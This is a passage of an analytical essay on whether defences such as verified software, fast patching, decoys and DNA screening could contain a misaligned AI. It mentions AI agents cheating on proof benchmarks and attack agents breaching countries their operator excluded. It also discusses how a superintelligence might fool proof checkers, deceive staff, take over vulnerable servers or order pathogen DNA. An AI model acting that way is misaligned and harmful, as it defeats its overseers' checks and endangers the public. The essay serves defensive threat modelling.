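*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked there too.

Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In one system, a user could hide a second command inside a request to read data, and the server would carry it out. The same server crashed if a request arrived in several pieces, because its programmers had assumed that requests always arrive whole.

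Two bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. Two of the tool bugs were the most worrying for security because they could make the tools approve incorrect programs.

Most of these bugs were in interface code of only a few hundred lines, which helps defenders who know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that detects 13 of the 16. But an AI attacker would presumably look in the same places, and it needs only one bug that the defenders missed.

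### AI is making proofs cheaper

Proofs are expensive mainly because experts write them by hand, so AI could make more software worth verifying. DafnyBench tests whether a model can fill in the missing hints in 782 Dafny programs. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, succeeded on 68%. In a later test, the best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

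Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for verified code. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates depend heavily on the problems. On the 77 classical algorithms in *AlgoVeri*, Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny was only 40%.

Real software consists of many parts that have to work together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can write and verify such software, using 43 Lean projects based on real software. For each project, the agent has 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with eight, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

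GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed were usually the hardest. They often depended on facts that must stay true throughout the program, and proving such facts also took most of the effort on seL4. An attacker can succeed by breaking a single unproved property, so 87% coverage is much less reassuring than it sounds. In a few cases, agents replaced a fast algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, which is often worthwhile in a security-critical program.

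Models have also made progress on seL4 itself. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the project. The best earlier result was 27%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model received relevant definitions and previously proved facts with each theorem, so it did not have to plan the whole proof as the original team did.

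Some recent projects are more ambitious. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct. Researchers guided it and reviewed its work but wrote none of the formal proof. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. Theorem Labs, in *lf-lean*, claims that AI produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook, and that people would have needed more than two and a half years to translate all 1,276.

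All of these are far smaller than the software AI can write without proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile Linux, but nobody has proved it correct.

The benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest kinds of software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that tests of AI provers in Coq contain almost no programs that do several things at once or share memory. The seL4 team avoided much of this difficulty by verifying a kernel that runs on a single processor, but most modern computers have more than one.

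Verified code is reaching ordinary users in small, critical pieces. According to Lean (2026), Amazon's cloud service uses a verified program to add the random noise that protects people's data in statistics. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and using Lean to prove properties of the code as its engineers wrote it. Small, widely shared components are good candidates for verification because one proof protects every system that uses them.

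### From provable software to provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use proof to control AI itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that people run powerful AI systems only with a proof that the systems meet human requirements. People would not have to understand or trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a simple checker could confirm it. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware to enforce such requirements, so that a machine would not run without a valid proof.

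*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out three components needed to guarantee that an AI is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up a program called Safeguarded AI to develop these tools.

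In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes the larger hopes for formal verification, mainly because proofs are about symbols, whereas the worst dangers from AI are physical. Proving that a DNA synthesizer will never make anything harmful would require an accurate mathematical model of what any DNA sequence can do in a human body, and biology is nowhere near having one. A physical guarantee also depends on the condition of the actual machine, which somebody would have to inspect and keep watching, since a proof can't show that nobody has tampered with it.

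Dickson's objection is convincing for laboratories and robots but much weaker for software. A program is already a string of symbols, so a model of it can be nearly exact, and seL4 shows that useful proofs are possible. Hardening also requires proving only that certain programs keep out any attacker, which is much less than proving that an AI is safe. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that an AI at large is limited only by the rules other systems enforce, and that this enforcement is only as reliable as the underlying software.

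### Attacking what the proof takes for granted

**The wrong specification.** The bank's program has a flaw that its proof does not rule out. A customer with $100 who "withdraws" minus $50 ends up with $150. The program still meets its specification, which requires only that the balance never go negative. The bank should also have required that a withdrawal never increase the balance. The proof would then fail until someone made the program reject negative amounts.

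Even experts often make mistakes like this. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

Defenders reply that a specification is easier to check than the program. The top-level specification of seL4 is about a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, and researchers can prove further security properties about it. Ye and colleagues also found several errors by letting AI agents submit proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy. That method can't detect a specification that can be satisfied but is too weak, like the bank's, so people still have to decide whether a specification covers everything they care about.

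**Hardware and side channels.** A proof about software assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Real processors have flaws, and they reveal information in ways the proof may not model. Suppose a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with more correct letters at the start then takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 208 guesses to find an eight-letter password in lowercase letters, instead of up to 209 billion.

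The confidentiality proof for seL4 does not cover such timing leaks. Programmers can write code that always takes the same time, and processor makers can verify parts of their designs. Defenders can also remove assumptions one at a time. The first seL4 proof trusted the compiler, but a later one covers the compiled program on one type of processor. Still, each fix deals with a problem that somebody has already thought of, and a superhuman attacker might find a physical effect that nobody has modeled. Unmodeled effects are the most serious gap when the AI can run on the same computer as the verified program. An AI that can reach the program only over a network has fewer effects to measure.

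Separation limits how far an attacker can spread from an unverified program, as it did on the helicopter, but it doesn't protect whatever that program is allowed to access. If a hospital runs its old patient database on seL4, an attacker who breaks into the database can still read every patient's record. Defenders can split such programs into smaller parts with fewer permissions, but this may be much harder for a database that every department uses than for a camera.

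**Human users.** The quadcopter's design kept untrusted programs away from the secret keys that protect its commands, and the designers assumed that nobody could guess the keys. But an AI that tricks an employee into handing over a key can give orders that the verified software correctly obeys. Proof can help only indirectly, by guaranteeing limits on what any single account can do. For example, a verified payment system could require two people to approve every large transfer, so the AI would have to deceive both.

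### Could a superintelligence fool the proof checker?

If a proof checker accepts even one false statement, ordinary logic may allow a proof of anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on a post by Kokotajlo, discusses a deal in which a superintelligence gives people tools for checking that it keeps its promises. He argues that even if people demanded mathematical proofs, the AI would design the tools to exploit bugs in the checker, or weaknesses in human minds, so that people misunderstand what the tools do.

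The threat from a bug in the proof checker depends on who writes the proof. Humans wrote the proof for the seL4 kernel, so a checker bug helps an escaped AI attack seL4 only if they accidentally relied on that bug and left a real flaw in the kernel. An AI that writes the proof itself can search for a bug and build the proof around it. Something like this already happens on a small scale. In Ye and colleagues' test, graders rejected as cheating 14% of GPT-5.5's attempts on the specifications it failed to prove. The graders' software looks for tricks such as adding the desired conclusion as an assumption.

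Defenders can keep the part of the proof system they have to trust very small. Isabelle, the system used for seL4, can export a proof for a separate, simple checker to confirm. Researchers have also verified some proof checkers, including Milawa and Candle. If people run a proof through several checkers written by different teams, the AI needs a single invalid proof that all of them accept. That would be far harder than finding a bug in one checker, unless the teams made the same mistake or the checkers ran on the same compromised computer.

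Ruthenis's worry about human minds is harder to answer, because no checker can verify that people have understood a specification. The benchmark developers whose work Sosso and colleagues audited accepted dozens of doubtful specifications even though nobody was trying to deceive them. People can reduce the danger by writing the specification themselves before an AI writes any code, and keeping it short enough for several of them to examine line by line. That is realistic for a kernel or a payment rule, but much less so for a proof that an AI will never harm anyone.

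## Can defenders fix flaws faster than AI attackers use them?

Hardly any software in use today comes with a mathematical proof of correctness, so its security depends on people finding and fixing its flaws in time. Somebody has to discover a flaw and report it to the maintainers, who then write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Attackers can get ahead at any stage. They may find the flaw first, hear about it through a leak, or wait for the patch and study what it changed.

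AI has made finding flaws much faster for both attackers and defenders. It has done less to speed up writing and installing fixes, which depends on overworked maintainers and on the owners of servers that nobody has updated for years. Attackers face fewer such delays. In August 2026, one attacker took less than four hours to go from an empty folder to a first break-in.

### Finding flaws is no longer the slow part

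AI developers let selected security researchers use their most capable models to look for flaws. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI does it with a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through its Daybreak initiative, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*.

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a Daybreak project for open-source software, in June 2026. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week turned up hundreds of bugs. The engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 bug reports across 19 projects, and many other findings stayed private while maintainers dealt with them. These bugs were already in the software, unlike the ones that organizers planted for DARPA's competition, but the count doesn't show how many an attacker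 could have exploited.

Each finding makes work for a maintainer, and some describe flaws that don't exist. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users, so the project has security engineers review the findings. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the programming language PHP, divided the work similarly when it scanned related projects. Its *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that the foundation's engineer concentrated on small tests that reproduce each suspected flaw. The maintainers then judged whether the flaw was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake, and only one maintainer reacted badly.

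That is encouraging, but someone has to be paid to prepare the reports. The PHP Foundation itself has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

### Two flaws in PHP, from discovery to installation

PHP runs about 70% of websites. The language manages memory automatically, but in October 2026 its maintainers disclosed two critical memory errors in the engine that runs PHP programs. Either one could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

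The security company Quarkslab had already audited PHP for two months in 2024, although The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts. The maintainers had also known about the underlying weakness for two years, but they didn't consider it urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions.

The weakness had seemed too complicated to exploit. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a researcher at the security company Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif used both AI and their own expertise to build working attacks. OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. The patch came out on October 21, about eleven weeks after Calif's discovery.

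The secret was hard to keep until then. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' catalog numbers began circulating the day before, and Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet ten hours before the patch was available. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts even earlier, on October 17, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Nobody has explained how that attacker knew about the flaws. Details could have leaked, or somebody could have found the flaws independently, as OpenAI and Wiz did.

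Installation was the slowest stage. The internet-scanning company Censys saw about 4.3 million PHP services move to a fixed version on each of October 22 and 23, but by October 26 the daily number had fallen to about 346,000, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that on October 30, nine days after the patch, 12.4 million services had switched and 29.6 million were still vulnerable. Roughly 30% of the vulnerable services Censys could identify had therefore installed the fix.

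The true share is probably higher, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing the version number that Censys reads. More than half of all PHP services hide their version. Even so, about 24 million of the services that show their version were running PHP 8.1 or older, for which the maintainers offered no ready-made update. The maintainers published corrected source code for three of those old versions, but someone has to build it into the software by hand.

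The disaster many people expected had not happened by late October. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, counted millions of attempted break-ins, but that count doesn't show how many succeeded. About a third of the suspicious requests Fastly recorded were labeled as defensive checks. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organization by October 26, and one security company had withdrawn its claim that a European government agency had been breached. Entrevue later reported that hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers in four countries.

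The number is low partly because attackers had to adapt each intrusion to the server's exact setup. That protection may not last, since adapting attacks to many targets is the sort of work AI agents do with little effort. Trail of Bits already claims to have an unreleased attack that works on standard setups. The count may also rise, because victims often confirm break-ins only weeks or months later, as a security specialist points out in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

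### Do the flaws run out?

In the earlier ten-flaw model, defenders win by fixing nearly every flaw, which works only if old code contains a limited number of them. If AI is depleting these flaws, later searches of the same code should find fewer.

The number of publicly reported flaws is still rising steeply. Discoveries in 2026 were on track to be about double the 2025 record, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in the previous November, according to Vicens and Anand's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). But these totals also grow when people search more programs, even if each program has fewer flaws left to find. A better test of whether flaws are running out would be to count how many a newer model finds in code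 that an older model has already searched.

Defenders can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the results of independent searches. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws in a program and another finds 40, 30 of which the first team also found. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws, so its 40 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be around 67. The teams have found 60 between them, so about seven remain. If they had only four flaws in common, the estimated total would be 500. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same kinds of flaws, which is likely when they use similar AI models.

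By this reasoning, it's mildly encouraging that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same two flaws in PHP, which may mean that few flaws that serious are within reach of current tools. But two days after the patch, PHP's maintainers disclosed a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions. The Cato Institute, a think tank, reports that within a month AI had also found a flaw in Java, another very widely used language.

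Jake Williams, a security consultant, expects more old flaws to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". He is probably right about the easy flaws, but the ones in PHP weren't easy, and human experts had already looked at the weakness behind them and moved on. Each more capable generation of models may find flaws in code where the previous generation seemed to have found them all, and a misaligned AI could belong to the newest generation.

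### From an empty folder to 395 organizations

An attacker doesn't need to discover new flaws if enough people are slow to install patches. PaperCut is print management software that many schools use. In late August 2026, its maker confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws and released emergency patches. It also urged customers to block access to the software from the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

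GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) reconstructs how one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used those flaws. GreyNoise is a security company that runs decoy systems to watch attackers. The attacker set up a workspace on August 31, four days after PaperCut's warning. AI agents did most of the work, and they broke into their first real victim three hours and 55 minutes later. About two hours after that, they had administrator control of the victim's whole network.

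The main campaign began the next morning. It reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2 the agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. An organization that installed the patch within four days would have escaped this attacker. One that aimed to patch within two weeks might have been breached more than a week before its deadline.

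The agents used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the safeguards on leading American models did not stop them. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but they broke into organizations in both.

GreyNoise found that the attacker had full administrator control in only 12 of the victim organizations. The attacker had not followed up on many of the others, so this number partly reflects the attacker's choices. Basic precautions also mattered. Some of the 12 had never fixed flaws known since 2021, or ran their printing software with administrator rights over the entire network. In at least one case, Cloudflare's firewall kept the attacker out.

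In November, Google described another case, in which an unknown attacker had set up a system of AI agents to study patches, prepare attacks and carry them out without a person approving each step. Google found stolen data on the attacker's server but, as Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes, did not establish that every attack worked.

### Decoys, and the minutes after an alarm

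AI attackers are better at breaking into a system than at going further once inside. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten advanced models, and all ten broke into its test system, a task Ensign called trivial. At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems reliably, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Defenders therefore still have a chance to catch an AI after it breaks in.

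Decoys are an inexpensive way to detect attackers. A defender plants a fake password or file that no employee has any reason to open, and opening it sets off an alarm. In a study by the security company Horizon3, 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. If an attacker encountered three decoys and each worked independently, an AI would avoid all three about 1% of the time and a human about 25%.

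Real decoys aren't independent, because an attacker that recognizes one will probably recognize the next. Horizon3 also sells security testing, and its chief executive, Snehal Antani, claims that good decoys can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He concedes in the same briefing that a capable attacker may see through them. He says the models fall for decoys because they were trained on public security reports, which don't show what a company's real internal data looks like. If he's right, better training data could fix this. Decoys are therefore a good defense against the AI agents of 2026 but probably add little to the containment ceiling, which depends on AIs that know what decoys look like.

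Defenders also have to act on alarms quickly. In the PaperCut campaign, the fastest attack went from first access to control of a whole network in five minutes. A security team that reads its alerts in the morning would be too late, so software has to respond on its own, for example by cutting a server off from the network.

That conflicts with a reasonable wish to keep people in charge. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, includes among its policy options requiring human authorization before defensive AI takes consequential actions. An AI that can shut down a hospital's network to stop a hacker could also do so by mistake, or on purpose if it were misaligned. Eurasia Review suggests a sensible compromise: managers approve a set of safe, temporary restrictions in advance. The software can then apply them in seconds, but a person must approve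 anything more drastic.

### When the repair causes the outage

Faster patching also has drawbacks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, several large American institutions suffered outages. Many people suspected a cyberattack or a rogue AI, but officials denied both.

| Organization | Cause given in public | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance | Stated by the Director of National Intelligence |
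| JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | Claimed by unnamed sources |
| Apple | Internal update | None established |
| Microsoft | Hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | None established |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Cable replacement that overloaded an older system | None established |

The evidence that patches caused the outages is strongest for the NSA. According to Conservative Free Press' *Legacy Tech Blindsides NSA*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that some of the agency's systems failed to restart after patching that followed the PHP discovery. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) relays a newspaper report that bank executives gave members of Congress a similar explanation, but that report relies on three unnamed sources.

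WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* reports that officials blamed the aviation agency's failure on cable work. Even that account is uncertain, because the transportation secretary said four days after the failure that the root cause was still unclear. Several experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) found it hard to believe that so many failures in one week were a coincidence. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

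Arithmetic makes the patching explanation plausible in general. Suppose each patch has a one in a thousand chance of bringing down something important. An organization that installs 60 patches a month would then have such a failure in about 6% of months, and one that installs 1,200 would have one in about 70%. Suppliers usually bundle many fixes into one update, which reduces the number of chances for failure, but organizations often install emergency patches without full testing, which makes each one riskier.

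Organizations could avoid much of this by rushing only the patches for flaws that attackers will use. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted by Vicens and Anand, says attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws published in 2026, or about 1.4%. But it is hard to know in advance which flaws those will be. Defenders normally fix the most severe flaws first, but a specialist at Palo Alto Networks warns that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a major attack. The safest way to reduce emergency patching is to find flaws before the software is released, because then nobody has to install a patch.

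### Why schools, hospitals and small firms fall behind

Many organizations are far from patching too fast. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and don't follow well-known good practice. The paper cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor login, which requires something besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

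The neglect has often made financial sense, because hackers working by hand chose victims worth the effort. In an invented example, breaking into a small clinic takes $5,000 of a hacker's time and brings in $1,000 on average, so the attack loses money however weak the clinic's defenses are. If AI agents cut the cost to $50, the same clinic becomes worth attacking. The PaperCut campaign fits this pattern. About 200 of its victims were in education, including an American high school that lost control of its network in seven minutes.

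When hackers steal customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm, so companies have less reason to prevent the theft. The paper finds that firms tend to raise security spending sharply after being attacked, so most of the improvement comes too late to protect the first victims.

Money isn't the only thing that keeps some defenders from updating their software. A firm whose website depends on an unsupported version of PHP can't simply update it, because its other programs may not work with the new version. PHP also runs inside network equipment and other devices whose owners may not know it's there. A hospital or water company has to weigh the risk of being hacked against the risk that an urgent patch will interrupt a service people depend on, and it may have to wait for a contractor to install the patch.

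AI tools for defenders don't remove these obstacles by themselves. GAO reports that cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, and difficulty fitting new tools into existing systems limit the use of these tools. A small utility with one computer technician can't do much about 500 software flaws that a model finds overnight, especially if the supplier has to fix them.

### Two different answers

Well-funded defenders can probably stay ahead of AI attackers on flaws that they or their allies find first. Researchers found the PHP flaws, and big operators had protection within hours. Cloudflare's filters were running about nine hours before the official disclosure. Large technology companies can also use AI to remove flaws before release, as Google did with a flaw in the SQLite database. Their main risks are an attacker with a better model and the outages that come with constant repair.

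The Cato Institute concludes that developers should keep building more advanced models so that defenders have better tools than attackers. Better tools help defenders find flaws, but they would have done little for PaperCut's customers, who already had a patch available and were attacked with a model that was not one of the restricted American models.

Poorly funded defenders are fixing flaws more slowly than attackers use them, and better models will probably widen the gap unless someone else protects these defenders. Cloudflare also gave its PHP protection to customers on its free plan, so a village school could have had the same filter as a bank. Software that the supplier runs on its own computers has a similar advantage because the supplier can patch it once for everyone. The PaperCut versions in the attack lacked this advantage because customers ran them themselves.

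Customers who rent servers usually look after their own software. This is probably why, at Hetzner, a large German hosting company, 80% of the PHP addresses that reported a version were still vulnerable about five days after the patch came out. Hosting companies could install urgent fixes by default or disconnect servers that stay vulnerable, but this would break some customers' websites.

Neglected servers matter for containment even if their owners have nothing worth stealing. If a rogue AI could take over one in a thousand of the 29.6 million PHP services that were still vulnerable at the end of October, it would control nearly 30,000 of them. Most ordinary web servers are too weak to run a large AI model, but the AI could still use them to hide where its attacks come from or to reach better-equipped machines on the same networks.

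## Can biodefense close off engineered pandemics?

Even perfectly secure software would leave people vulnerable to disease. A contagious pathogen suits an attacker with few resources because its victims spread it. Esvelt (2022) points out in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that COVID-19, a fairly mild pandemic, killed more people than any nuclear weapon has.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks pandemic weapons are nearly useless to powerful states, because nobody can aim them and they spread slowly. He worries more about "zealots", who want mass death and can be deterred only by the prospect of failure. A misaligned AI could be as skilled and patient as a state and as indifferent to the consequences as a zealot, since no pathogen can infect it. It would have a reason to hold back only if it still needed human workers.

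Esvelt's plan is to delay attackers' access to pandemic agents, detect outbreaks early and defend people against infection. He wrote it with human terrorists in mind, and some parts work better against an AI than others.

### Delay: research limits and DNA screening

To delay engineered pandemics, Esvelt wants governments to stop funding the search for viruses that could start new pandemics, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet credibly identified one. The US government adopted a policy on high-risk biology in July 2026. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health said that under the policy, some research counts as too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives pathogens new abilities.

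A year earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had complained in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut such research down. The new policy partly addresses his complaint, though it came more than six years after the pandemic began. Limits on research will also give less protection against an AI that can make the discoveries itself, although it would probably still need laboratory experiments to test its design.

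Laboratories often order DNA from specialized companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this process from the point of view of a supplier that screens. He wants mandatory rules, partly because companies that skip the checks save money and can win orders that careful ones refuse.

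Esvelt projected that universal screening could reduce unauthorized access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold. He expected it to stop individuals, but not well-resourced groups that don't depend on commercial suppliers.

The United States has tightened its screening rules. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must now use screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight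 years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned that the policy leaves out the many machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but they don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for all its new work.

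Privately funded laboratories don't have to follow the policy. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers and would test that screening with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking for such a law, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports.

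American law can't cover the whole market either. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign companies that want American customers might adopt American rules. She also mentions efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

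Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Those would be good results for voluntary screening, but a determined buyer will look for the suppliers that don't screen. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that screening could become less robust than they had hoped as technology advances. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers.

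An escaped AI would have to pose as a legitimate customer or find a real one to order DNA for it. Suppliers now also report suspicious orders to the authorities, so a failed attempt could expose the AI. An AI that a university trusts to run its experiments would already have an approved customer's account, so only the sequence check could block its order.

### How much does AI add to the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had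 already done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make a virus. Their median risk estimate for that world was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard. Developers would have to keep the most capable models' parameters private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and major economies would have to mandate DNA screening. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

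That estimate is encouraging, but it depends on policies that mostly don't exist. Capable open-weight models are available, and the new American rules cover only federally funded buyers. The survey also asked about people misusing AI. Blocking dangerous requests from users wouldn't stop a misaligned AI from trying to make a pathogen itself, so most of the benefit against such an AI would have to come from screening. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would also fall far short of a takeover.

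Written tests may be a poor guide to how people perform in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks. The three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their usual biological safety filters.

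Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group still got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

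Participants had trouble getting accurate help from the models, which often recommended the wrong materials. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND also found frequent wrong advice and suggests that participants' lack of manual skill wasn't the only problem. The trial is good evidence about the mid-2025 models it used, but better models could fix the bad advice, so it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

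The result surprised the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict it, and the median guess for the AI group was 27%. The virologists' median was furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

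Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any of their percentages. A rogue AI might also avoid beginners. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people had the skills to make a virus from its genetic sequence. An AI would need to deceive or hire only one of them, though anyone it approached could report it.

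### Detecting a disease nobody has seen before

Most medical tests detect a particular pathogen, so they can't be developed until someone has identified it. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport. Software then searches for fragments that become exponentially more common, as the genes of any spreading pathogen must. This could reveal a disease even if people carry it for months before they feel ill.

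Esvelt estimated that daily sequencing at all 328 official entry points to the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic network at major airports around the world might cost only tens of millions. He argued on biological grounds that no pandemic agent could evade such a system, but that doesn't establish how early the system would detect one. At a single site, enough people have to be infected for the growth in the agent's genetic material to stand out from everything else in the sewage. Comparing several sites helps, because the same unfamiliar genetic fragments may appear at all of them.

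An early warning helps only if people act on it. If cases double every three days, about a fifth as many people will be infected when a warning comes a week earlier. Officials could easily lose that week arguing over whether the signal is real, much as OpenAI's staff lost weeks after the first warnings about its agents.

### Clean air and respirators

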